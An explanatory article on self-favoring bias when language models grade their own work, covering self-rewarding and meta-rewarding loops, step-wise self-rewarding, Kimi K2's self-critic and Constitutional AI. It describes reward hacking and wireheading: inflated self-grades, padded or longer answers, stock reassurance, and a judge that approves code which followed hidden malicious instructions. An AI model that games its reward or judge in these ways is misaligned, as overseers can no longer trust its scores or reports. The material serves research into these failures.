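# Self-favoring bias in language models trained on their own rewards and critiques

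## Models that judge their own work, and what favoring oneself means

Self-favoring bias is a language model's tendency to rate its own output higher than outside evidence supports. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots and coding assistants run on language models. Developers now also use these models to grade other models' work and the models' own, and they use many of the grades in training. If a model overrates its own habits and then learns from its own ratings, it may end up with more of those habits and rate itself higher still. The size of the bias is in dispute, as is whether training increases it.

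### How a language model learns after pretraining

Most of the time spent building a language model goes into pretraining, the stage in which the model only practices predicting text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents how the Allen Institute for AI built one family of models. Pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days that the larger model needed from start to finish. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may add three more, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned from.

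The remaining nine days or so went to post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant by further adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to imitate them.

Training on preferences comes next. It uses preference pairs, each containing a request, two answers, and a label showing which answer was preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label the pairs, and developers use them to train a reward model, a second network that reads an answer and outputs a number predicting how well people would like it. That number is the reward, which the language model is trained to increase. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither the reward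 model nor reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

In the last stage, a program gives the reward by checking whether the math answer matches or the code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes this as the only stage whose judge "cannot be sweet-talked". A reward model is itself a model, so flattery or padding can fool it.

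### Why models replaced the human graders

A judge is a language model that developers prompt to score, rank or criticize text. The same model can write a summary in response to one prompt and grade it in response to another. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that tells the judge to award up to five points. An answer earns the first for being at all relevant, the next three for coverage, usefulness and clarity, and the fifth for expert quality. The judge writes a short justification followed by the score, which is used in training in place of a human judgment.

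The most obvious reason to use models as judges is money. Even Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who study bias in model grading in *Pride and Prejudice*, found it too expensive to get human ratings for every translation in their experiments. They used an automatic metric instead and had one graduate student annotate samples of 50 as a check. Training needs far more grades than that. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the second stage of Olmo 3's post-training included 125,000 preference pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winners and losers from the responses of 23 open models.

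Program-checked rewards are also cheap, but many tasks have no checkable answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that models trained on such rewards did about as well as a model trained with a learned grader on math-like benchmarks, but far worse on open-ended ones. A judge model scored the open-ended benchmarks. A second judge gave lower marks throughout, but the model trained with the learned grader kept its advantage. The company Moonshot AI also cites the lack of checkable answers on its Kimi website as the reason its large open model, Kimi K2, acts as its own critic, which it says provides "scalable, rubric-based feedback for non-verifiable tasks".

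Yuan and colleagues also argue that if people supply the grades, human ability may limit what the model can learn, and a system meant to exceed people would need better feedback than people can give. That is a reason to want a superhuman judge, but it is not evidence that the model is one.

A judge that reasons at length before scoring can use at least as much computing power as the model it grades, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Judges also make errors that have nothing to do with authorship. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed judges two summaries and then swapped the order. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58%, and Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, 89%. Such judges will sometimes pick their own summaries simply because of the order.

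### Four questions about a self-judging loop

Setups where a model judges its own work differ a good deal, and a finding about one may not hold for another. Each can be described by who writes the work, who judges it, what the judgment changes, and what outside evidence is used.

The writer and judge are often "the same model" only in a loose sense. In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote integration problems, solved them and graded the solutions. Training updated the solver but not the judge. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which concerns models that reason about sound, the judge is a copy that the developers update periodically. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, had each new version of their model grade its own answers.

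A model's judgment of its own work can change a single answer or the model's weights. Xu and colleagues studied the first case in self-refinement, where a model writes a translation, criticizes it and revises it, keeping the revision only if it gives the revision a higher score. The judgment has no effect on the model after the conversation ends. When a judgment is used in training as a preference pair or a reward, it changes the weights and affects the model's later answers to all users.

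Outside evidence means anything that the loop does not produce itself, such as human grades, tests, reference answers, or the verdict of an unrelated judge. It is rarely absent, though it is sometimes easy to miss. Yuan and colleagues started from 3,200 human-written examples. They also taught the model to grade with 1,630 sample evaluations, which they kept only where the resulting order of answers agreed with human rankings. During the later training rounds, they used Claude 2, a model from another company, to decide when to stop. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes heavier use of outside evidence, with human preference data at the start, rubrics from human annotators, and continual correction of the critic on tasks that have checkable answers.

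| Loop | Who writes | Who judges | What the judgment changes | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement, Xu and colleagues | One model | The same model | One answer | None while revising |
| Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | The model in training | Its current version | Weights, through preference pairs | Human examples and rankings at the start; Claude 2 for stopping |
| *RLSR* | The model in training | Its starting version | Weights, through rewards | None |
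| *AudioRSI* | The model in training | A copy, refreshed periodically | Weights, through rewards | A check on the final answer |
| *Kimi K2* | The model in training | The same model as critic | Weights, through rewards | Preference data, human rubrics, checkable tasks |

A model trained on its own judgments can improve without outside evidence. In *RLSR*, the model's score on a set of problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest, rose to 43% before levelling off. The contest problems measured progress but supplied none of the training signal.

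### Four things that often share a name

Papers use the terms "self-preference", "self-enhancement bias", "self-bias" and "narcissism" inconsistently, sometimes for the same phenomenon and sometimes for different ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), for instance, treats the first two as synonyms. The terms cover at least four different things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. In the example, a model writes one-sentence summaries of news articles and also grades summaries from 1 to 10. Human readers give its latest summary a 6.

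Score inflation is the average amount by which a model's scores for its own output exceed the scores others give that output. If a model gives its own summary a 9 and readers give it a 6, the inflation is three points. If the model also gives a 9 to a rival's summary that readers rate 6, it is lenient but doesn't favor itself. In an example from Xu and colleagues, who score translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), GPT-4 gave its second revision of a Yoruba sentence a 0, while the human rater gave it −11. They call such gaps "self-bias", which they define as a model's tendency to favor its own generation. But their statistic only compares the model's scores for its own output with the true scores, so a model that was equally lenient with other writers' text would get the same result.

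Self-preference means choosing one's own output over another model's more often than its quality warrants. Suppose a model correctly gives its own summary a 6 but gives another model's equally good summary a 4. It hasn't inflated its own score, but it will pick its own summary every time. Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on news summaries and found that all three disproportionately chose their own. A high rate of choosing one's own output is weak evidence of bias by itself, since a stronger model should win most comparisons with a weaker one.

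A model shows self-attribution bias when it rates the same text more favorably because the text appears as its own earlier message. The term comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the model gives a summary a 4 when a user pastes it into a new conversation, and a 6 when the identical words appear as the model's own previous message. Differences in quality or style cannot explain the gap, because the text is the same. This is self-attribution bias even if the human score is also 6, so that the model's rating is not inflated, and the model may still choose fairly between two summaries that a user puts side by side. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a judge "you wrote this" typically moved its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Placing the text in the model's own turn moved them much more, especially when the model had written it.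 In one of their settings, this placement made a judge five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. Africa and Ting distinguish wireheading from the wider category of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting a measure that works as designed but captures the goal badly. For example, a summarizer rewarded for word count can hack the reward by padding its sentences, without wireheading. It would be wireheading if its reward were the grade it gave its own summary and it learned to write 10 regardless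 of quality.

That second case also shows up as score inflation, so people confuse the two, but either can occur alone. A model could add a line to its summary telling a separate judge to award full marks, yet still grade the summary 6 when asked for its own opinion. Conversely, Africa and Ting trained models whose self-grades had no effect on their reward, so inflating those grades could not earn them any. The models still graded their own summaries about 0.55 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

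"Favoring itself" here describes a model's behavior, without assuming that the model has a motive or any belief about who wrote a text. Panickssery and colleagues state that they use "self" in an empirical sense, and note that a model can prefer its own texts without recognizing them as its own.

### The two claims

To test whether a language model has a self-favoring bias, researchers compare its judgments with outside evidence at a single point in time. The main difficulty is that a model that can't tell which answer is better may judge inconsistently, which can look like bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier self-preference experiments with a control for this problem, and the control accounted for most of the effect, but not all.

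The other claim is that training on the bias makes it grow. Testing this requires tracking self-scores and external scores over successive rounds of training, since a single comparison can't show growth. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between the two scores grew over ten rounds, but those were rounds of revision, with the model's weights fixed.

Self-favoring bias doesn't necessarily grow when a model trains on its own scores. In Yuan and colleagues' training loop, the model writes four answers to each request, scores them, and trains on the pair made up of the highest and the lowest. If the fair scores are 4, 3, 3 and 2, a judge that adds a point to each reports 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the pair stays the same. If the judge gave all four a perfect 5, there would be no pair, because ties are dropped. The model also can't prefer itself to a rival, since it wrote all four answers. For the bias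 to reinforce itself in this loop, the judge has to overrate some of its own answers more than others, perhaps those most typical of its style. The typical answer then wins, and DPO makes such answers more common. These protections don't apply where the self-grade is the reward, as in Africa and Ting's wireheading experiment, because the model gains directly by giving itself a higher grade.

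## How a self-rewarding loop trains a model

Yuan and colleagues introduced the self-rewarding loop in January 2024. They began with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and trained it on human-written examples to produce M1. They then trained M1 on answers it had written and scored, which produced M2, and trained M2 in the same way to produce M3. How much of a model's bias as a judge reaches the next version depends on how each step uses the scores.

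### One round of training

The 3,200 examples that taught M1 to answer requests came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people also ranked the answers. Yuan and colleagues used only opening exchanges in English with the top-ranked answer. M1 also had to learn to judge answers, but the collection had no written justifications or scores out of five. So they trained a preliminary model on the 3,200 examples, had it write the evaluations, and checked these against the human rankings. Many evaluations gave a 4, so they discarded some of those to make the scores less lopsided, which left 1,630. The ranking check can catch an evaluation that puts a worse answer first, but not one that gets the order right and scores every answer a point too high.

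The judge's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. The preliminary model agreed on 65.1% of pairs with the five-criterion prompt, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described the scores as multiple-choice levels of quality.

After M1, each round has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests after reading eight sample requests.
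2. The current version of the model in training writes four answers to each request. Sampling is partly random, so the answers differ.
3. The same version scores each answer three times, and the three scores are averaged because they vary from one attempt to the next.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become the preferred and rejected halves of a preference pair.
5. DPO training on the pairs produces the next version.

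M1's scores yielded 3,964 preference pairs and M2's yielded 6,942. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only the good answers as further examples to imitate, but the model improved only when it trained on the rejected answers as well.

### What DPO does with a pair

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood at the start of the round. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

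loss = −log σ(A − B)

A = β × log [p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)]

B = β × log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)]

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and p_ref is the probability the reference copy gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the reference.

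At the start the two models are identical, so A and B are both 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. A becomes 0.5 and B becomes −1.5, so their difference is 2 and the loss drops to about 0.13. Separating this pair further would reduce the loss only slightly, so pairs that the model still gets wrong have more influence on the next update.

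The judge's scores only determine which answer is preferred and which is rejected. They don't appear in the formula, so a pair with scores of 5 and 1 has the same loss as a pair with scores of 4.33 and 4 if the model gives the corresponding answers the same probabilities. The formula also doesn't include the reason one answer won. If the preferred answer was more accurate, longer and more cheerful, training pushes the model toward all three.

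### What three rounds changed

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, all categories (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, math, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
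| GSM8K (school math problems) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 everyday requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. M3's win rate was about twice M1's and higher than Claude 2's 17.19%. GPT-4 also compared the versions directly on 256 other requests, where M3 beat M2 on 47.7%, lost on 12.5% and tied on the rest. Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and also found that later versions had a larger advantage over the preliminary model.

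Most of the rise in judging agreement came from the 1,630 judging examples, which took it from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added only three points. The test answers were also written by people, so the test didn't measure whether the judge is accurate about the model's own answers, as the loop requires. Even on the human answers, a perfect score was a poor sign of quality. Of the answers to which M3 gave a 5, people had ranked only 43.2% as the best answer to the request. Each request had fewer than three answers on average, so picking at random would have been right about a third of the time.

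Results on standard benchmarks were weaker. M3 scored 4.4 points lower than M1 on ARC-Challenge and 3.6 points lower on Natural Questions, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues describe this as roughly maintaining performance and note that OpenAI had seen similar losses when it trained models on human preferences. The win rate on AlpacaEval also failed to improve in only a few categories of requests, including mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers suggest that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that the Open Assistant requests contained too little reasoning.

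The paper acknowledges several other weaknesses. Answers more than doubled in length, and graders are known to associate length with quality, so some of the gain may come from length alone. The researchers don't know whether, or under what conditions, the loop can produce reward hacking. They ran only three rounds with one model. Language models also supplied both the training signal (Llama) and many of the final grades (GPT-4). If GPT-4 has a self-preference, it would probably have hurt M3 on AlpacaEval, where the opponent was GPT-4 Turbo. But if GPT-4 and the Llama judge both prefer long answers, that would have helped M3, and the final grades would not have revealed it.

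### Which biases survive the ranking

The next table is an invented example in which one model writes four answers to a request. The third column has the scores a fair grader would give, and the last two columns have the scores from two biased judges.

| Answer | Length in words | Fair score | Judge adds 1 to every answer | Judge adds 0.4 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
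| B | 250 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| C | 400 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| D | 500 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

A fair judge prefers A and rejects D. So does the judge that adds a point to every score, and because DPO uses only the pair and not the scores, this inflation doesn't affect the weights. The judge that rewards length prefers D and rejects A, which trains the model toward the worse response.

If the judge adds a bonus of b points per hundred words, A's lead over D is 1 − 3.5b, because A scores one point higher when judged fairly and D is 350 words longer. The judge prefers D once b exceeds about 0.29. At 0.2, A still wins by 4.3 to 4.0. A weak bias therefore reverses the preference only when the candidates are close in quality, and a single model's answers to the same request are often close.

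Uniform inflation is harmless except near the top of the scale. If the judge adds 1.5 points to every score and can't go above 5, A and B both get a 5, and the better of the two no longer has an advantage. The model then learns less from each round, although it doesn't learn anything false.

Self-preference could affect this loop only if developers added other models' answers to the pool. Self-attribution bias is also unlikely to have much effect, since the judge reads each answer as quoted text in a new prompt, where nothing marks it as the model's own earlier message. The remaining source of bias is the judge's preference for features that vary among the model's own answers.

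The scoring prompt has one such preference built in. It awards the fourth point only if the answer is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", while answers that read like a blog post or search result can still earn the third. An answer in the usual chatbot style can therefore outscore an equally useful one in a different style. Yuan and colleagues didn't test how much this criterion contributed to the results.

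A judge that favors answers for being longer would produce this growth in length. Longer answers would win, the next version would learn to write them, and that version would then be the next judge. The growth doesn't prove that the judge has this bias, though, since some of the longer answers may have been better.

### Training the judge as well

The original loop trains the model to answer, and the model's judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added training for the judge. The same model takes a third role as meta-judge, comparing two judgments of the same answer and picking the more accurate one.

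Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In each round the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and scored every answer eleven times. To train the judge, they took the answer to each request whose eleven scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and a rating system like the one used in chess turned the wins into a ranking. The best and worst judgments then formed a preference pair for DPO. The model trained on these judgment pairs in the first two rounds and only on its answers in the last two.

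They also changed how the loop picks answers, because they attribute the growing length in the earlier work to a judge that favors long answers. Their method treats all answers scored near the top as equally good and prefers the shortest of them. Among the answers scored near the bottom, it rejects the longest. Applied to the judge in the table above that favors length, with "near" meaning within 40% of the range of scores, the method prefers C and rejects B. This reduces the effect of the length bias without removing it. The preferred answer is still worse than the rejected one, but by 0.4 points instead of a full point, and it is 150 words longer instead of 350.

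Over four rounds of meta-rewarding, the average answer grew only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, after a statistical correction for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The original self-rewarding loop with the same length control reached 35.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, meta-rewarding scored 29.1% and self-rewarding scored 27.3%, with overlapping margins of error. There is also little sign that meta-rewarding produced a better judge. When each judge picked the best and worst of the starting model's answers, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the picks after meta-rewarding and 64.4% after self-rewarding.

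The judge's scores changed much more than its accuracy. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. Over two rounds of training, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The answers in this test all came from the unchanged starting model, so better answers can't explain the rise.

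This is the clearest case among these experiments of a loop that trains a model to inflate its scores, because the cancellation described above no longer applies. A judge that scores every answer a point too high still ranks the answers correctly, but judgments of the same answer differ in how generous they are. A meta-judge that leans toward high scores will pick the more generous judgment, and DPO then makes the judge more generous. Wu and colleagues report that the higher scores made it harder to tell answers apart, and that the judge improved little on answers from other sources. They don't show whether the judge became more generous to its own kind of answer than to others.

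### Judging one step at a time

The original method was weak at mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring caused this, because a long solution with one bad step among many good ones is hard to grade as a whole. In their tests, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two versions of a single step.

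Their loop therefore works step by step. The model proposes six versions of the next step, compares each with the others, and counts the wins. Because it only compares versions, there are no scores to inflate. The versions with the most and the fewest wins become a preference pair. The solution continues from the winner, and the process repeats until the model reaches an answer.

The initial training relied heavily on other models. OpenAI's o1 split 28,889 existing solutions into steps. For the judging examples, a separate model trained on labelled reasoning steps picked the better and worse steps, and o1 wrote the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues kept only the comparisons where o1's verdict matched the separate model's and stayed the same when the two steps were swapped.

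| Average accuracy on six math benchmarks | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop, 7-billion-parameter model | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| Step-by-step loop, same model | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| Original loop, 72-billion-parameter model | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| Step-by-step loop, same model | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

The difference is less certain than these averages make it look. Two of the six benchmarks are short competition exams with about 30 and 40 questions, judging by their score steps of 3.3 and 2.5 points. The large model's drop in the last round of the original loop comes entirely from these two exams and amounts to about six questions. Most of its gain under the step-by-step loop also comes from them, and on the other four benchmarks it gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points over the three rounds.

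In this experiment, self-rewarding improved the models' mathematics but barely changed their ability to judge it. On 500 test comparisons, the larger model's judging accuracy was 95.6% both before and after self-rewarding, and the smaller model's went from 92.8% to 92.2%.

Comparing steps also didn't keep the judge's preferences from reaching the model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the larger model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5 while the average step grew from 61 to 97 tokens, so total length hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues link this shift to the models' preferences as judges, and a preference for longer steps would have this effect. They also consider the longer steps higher quality, but the benchmark gains are only weak evidence of that.

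### A model as its own critic in production

Moonshot AI used a related loop to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several answers to a request whose result no program can check, such as a request for creative writing. It then ranks the answers by comparing pairs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Moonshot uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but the training formula subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same request, so an equal bonus for every answer cancels out, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

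A bonus for a particular feature doesn't cancel out, and several of Moonshot's rules seem intended to block the most obvious bonuses. One rule bars answers from opening with a compliment to the user. Another forbids "any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good". Without that rule, the model would learn to argue for its answers' high rank if such arguments worked on the critic. Moonshot also penalizes answers that exceed a length limit. For instructions that a judge has to evaluate, it added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed them.

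The rules also forbid disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. Moonshot acknowledges that, as a result, the critic may favor confident answers to questions that don't have a certain answer, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. This is in effect a feature bonus that people wrote into the rubric, and the loop trains it into the weights just as it would an accidental one.

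Moonshot continually corrects the critic on checkable tasks, on the theory that better judgment there carries over to other tasks. Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard on July 17, 2025, based on more than 3,000 human votes. But the ranking reflects everything that went into the model, so it doesn't measure how much the self-critic contributed or whether the critic rated its own model's answers fairly.

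Two 2026 studies that compare self-generated criteria with outside criteria reach different results. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric before it writes its answer, and a separate model does the checking. Training on a self-generated reward alone gave an average of 68.1 across five measures, compared with 74.6 for training on reference rubrics alone. The self-generated reward did worse on all five, by 0.9 to 10.6 points.

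*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports more favorable results for self-judging. Its models carry out long tasks by dividing them into subtasks. When a small model wrote the criteria for each subtask and applied them to its own work, it succeeded on 72.3% of tasks. When Kimi, a much larger outside model, wrote and applied the criteria instead, the figure was 73.1%, a difference the researchers treat as normal variation between runs. After the small model had also been trained to write criteria, its self-evaluation did 1.7 points better than Kimi's evaluation, a modest lead compared with that 0.8-point difference.

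The two studies probably disagree in part because their criteria were trained differently. In the second study, the researchers also tried rewarding criteria simply for spreading scores apart, and performance got worse. They suggest that when one model both does the work and evaluates it, its criteria can draw distinctions unrelated to success, and they recommend training the criteria on verified successes and failures.

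## Constitutional self-critique and AI feedback

Developers were training models on the models' own judgments more than a year before Yuan and colleagues published their self-rewarding loop. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a method in which people write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a model applies them to its own answers. The researchers wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, and they wanted to train it without asking people to label harmful answers. Human labels had made their earlier assistant evasive because the labelers rewarded non-answers.

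### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only on human preferences for helpfulness, so it would help with almost anything. Bai and colleagues gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which doesn't exist.

The researchers then ask the model, in the same conversation, to identify ways in which its last response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers next ask it to rewrite the response without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model advises strongly against the hack and warns of legal trouble. For training, the researchers pair the user's request with this revision and leave out the first answer and the critique.

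Bai et al. (2022) had a helpful model critique and revise its response to each of 182,831 requests meant to elicit harmful answers. The model did this four times per request, using one of 16 principles drawn at random each time. They then trained a pretrained model to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. Reward models trained only on human labels scored the revisions as more harmless but less helpful after each round. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm.

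This stage doesn't check whether each revision is better than the answer it replaces. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formal condition for the method to work as the revision scoring higher than the original. In Xu and colleagues' self-refinement, the model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the original. Here every revision goes into the training data, so a model that overrates its first draft can't keep that draft instead of the revision, but bad revisions are also included.

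### Picking the better answer

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model reads the request, both answers (labelled A and B) and a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The feedback model is usually a pretrained model that has not been trained as an assistant. The label is the pair of probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word.

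Suppose the wifi request comes up again. Answer A says only "I can't help with that", while answer B explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbor for the password. If the feedback model gives the two letters log-probabilities of −1.20 and −0.36, the probabilities are about 0.30 and 0.70. Bai and colleagues use such labels to train a preference model, which is their name for a reward model. The usual training formula pushes its scores toward

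σ(score of B − score of A) = 0.70

where σ is the same function as in DPO. The equation holds when B's score is higher by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning on these scores follows, as in RLHF.

Unlike in DPO, the strength of the feedback model's preference matters here. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the feedback model favors the one containing a certain phrase by 0.55 to 0.45. The preference model then learns a score gap of only 0.20. This bias can still do damage if it is consistent, because the assistant can gain 0.20 on every answer by adding the phrase.

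Bai and colleagues saw behavior of this kind when they trained models for too long. Some models became overly harsh, and others added stock reassurance to most of their answers to provocative requests. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." They call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The assistant was exploiting the preference model, a form of reward hacking that doesn't require the assistant to prefer its own work.

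Bai and colleagues tried several remedies, including principles that discourage overreaction and labels averaged over all 16 principles. They also had the helpful model act as judge and write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The resulting labels were almost always close to 0 or 1, and a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 between the two answers. They limited these labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, which reduces the largest gap to about 0.41. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The evidence for most of these remedies is the researchers' impression of the answers.

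Crowdworkers who talked with the finished assistants judged the ones trained with the constitutional method more harmless than an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison probably favors the constitutional method somewhat, because the workers were told to prefer answers that weren't evasive, while the other assistant had learned from older labels that rewarded evasiveness.

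### Where a self-favoring bias could enter

Unlike the judge in a self-rewarding loop, the feedback model labels the pairs only once, and the preference model stays fixed during reinforcement learning. A biased judge can therefore influence the assistant, but the assistant doesn't judge its successor. Bai and colleagues suggest updating the preference model with new AI feedback as training proceeds. That would keep it accurate on the assistant's newer answers, but would let a bias build up if the assistant supplied the feedback.

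Human judgment also plays a larger part than the term "AI feedback" suggests. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. People also trained the starting model and wrote the principles and the sample judgments in the prompts. However, the training labels for which answer is less harmful come only from a model.

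The principles make the standard of judgment visible and easy to change. Using several also reduces the effect of any one wording, whereas Yuan and colleagues' judge always uses the same five-point prompt. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since Bai and colleagues got similar harmlessness scores with fewer principles, and *C3AI* (2025) built an effective constitution from 15 of 58 candidates. But a model still interprets words like "wise" and "friendly", and a principle requiring politeness favors polite answers.

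| Step | How the bias could enter | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | The model may be lenient toward text in its own earlier turn | The instruction can ask directly for faults, and the model rewrites the answer regardless |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | The model's habits of style go into the weights unfiltered | The stage runs only once |
| Comparison | The feedback model may prefer answers that resemble its own text | Both answers come from one model, the principles vary, and close calls count for less |
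| Reinforcement learning | The assistant can exploit anything that the preference model overrates | The judge doesn't change, and human comparisons cover helpfulness |

Self-attribution bias is most likely in the critique step, because the model criticizes its own message in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that judges become more lenient in this position. Some of the published critiques look lenient. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model wrote that its first revision was "perfect". That revision was a sensible answer that mentioned food banks, so this is weak evidence of bias. Two rounds later, the model wrote that its answer might be too intense for young children, although the request didn't mention any. Bai and colleagues report that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticism, which is the opposite of what favoritism would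 produce.

No published study appears to have measured self-preference in a constitutional pipeline. Bai and colleagues tested how often models picked the better of two answers in 438 comparisons, but they did not test whether the models' errors favored answers that resembled their own. A direct test would have the feedback model compare the assistant's answers with an unrelated model's answers that people had rated equally good.

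The version with written reasoning would be more interesting to test because its judge, the helpful model, also wrote the revisions that the assistant learned to imitate. The judge may therefore be grading answers in a style close to its own, which could give the more typical answer in each pair an advantage.

### Whether the critiques help

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Smaller models' revisions were more harmless when the models wrote a critique first, but for large models critiques helped only slightly. The researchers kept critiques in their main experiments, partly because they give some view of the model's reasoning.

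OpenAI researchers had found almost the reverse pattern earlier that year. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models of five sizes to summarize some aspect of a passage, critique the summary and improve it. One critique pointed out that a summary of a story about a king should have said that the story was set in a video game. Small models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without a critique. Large models improved their summaries, but revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. When the researchers also picked the best of eight revisions made without a critique, that method may have done better than using critiques.

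The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. An answer that recommends a hacking app has an obvious fault, and the critique mainly reminds a small model what to remove. A missing detail in a summary is harder to find, and a small model that can't find it can't write a useful critique. Saunders and colleagues also let the model keep its original answer if it judged the revision to be worse. Without that option, small models did very badly at revising from critiques, so in this case the model's judgment of its own work helped protect against bad revisions.

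*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) later repeated the method with a small model, Llama 3 8B, which criticized and revised its own answers and was then trained on all the revisions. In the second stage, GPT-4o picked the better answers. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but a general measure of conversation quality dropped by 9.8%, and the final model sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries. Zhang traced the repetition to the first-stage training, because many of the revisions contained repeated emojis. Since GPT-4o was the second-stage judge, neither the safety gain nor the repetition depended on the small model preferring its own answers.

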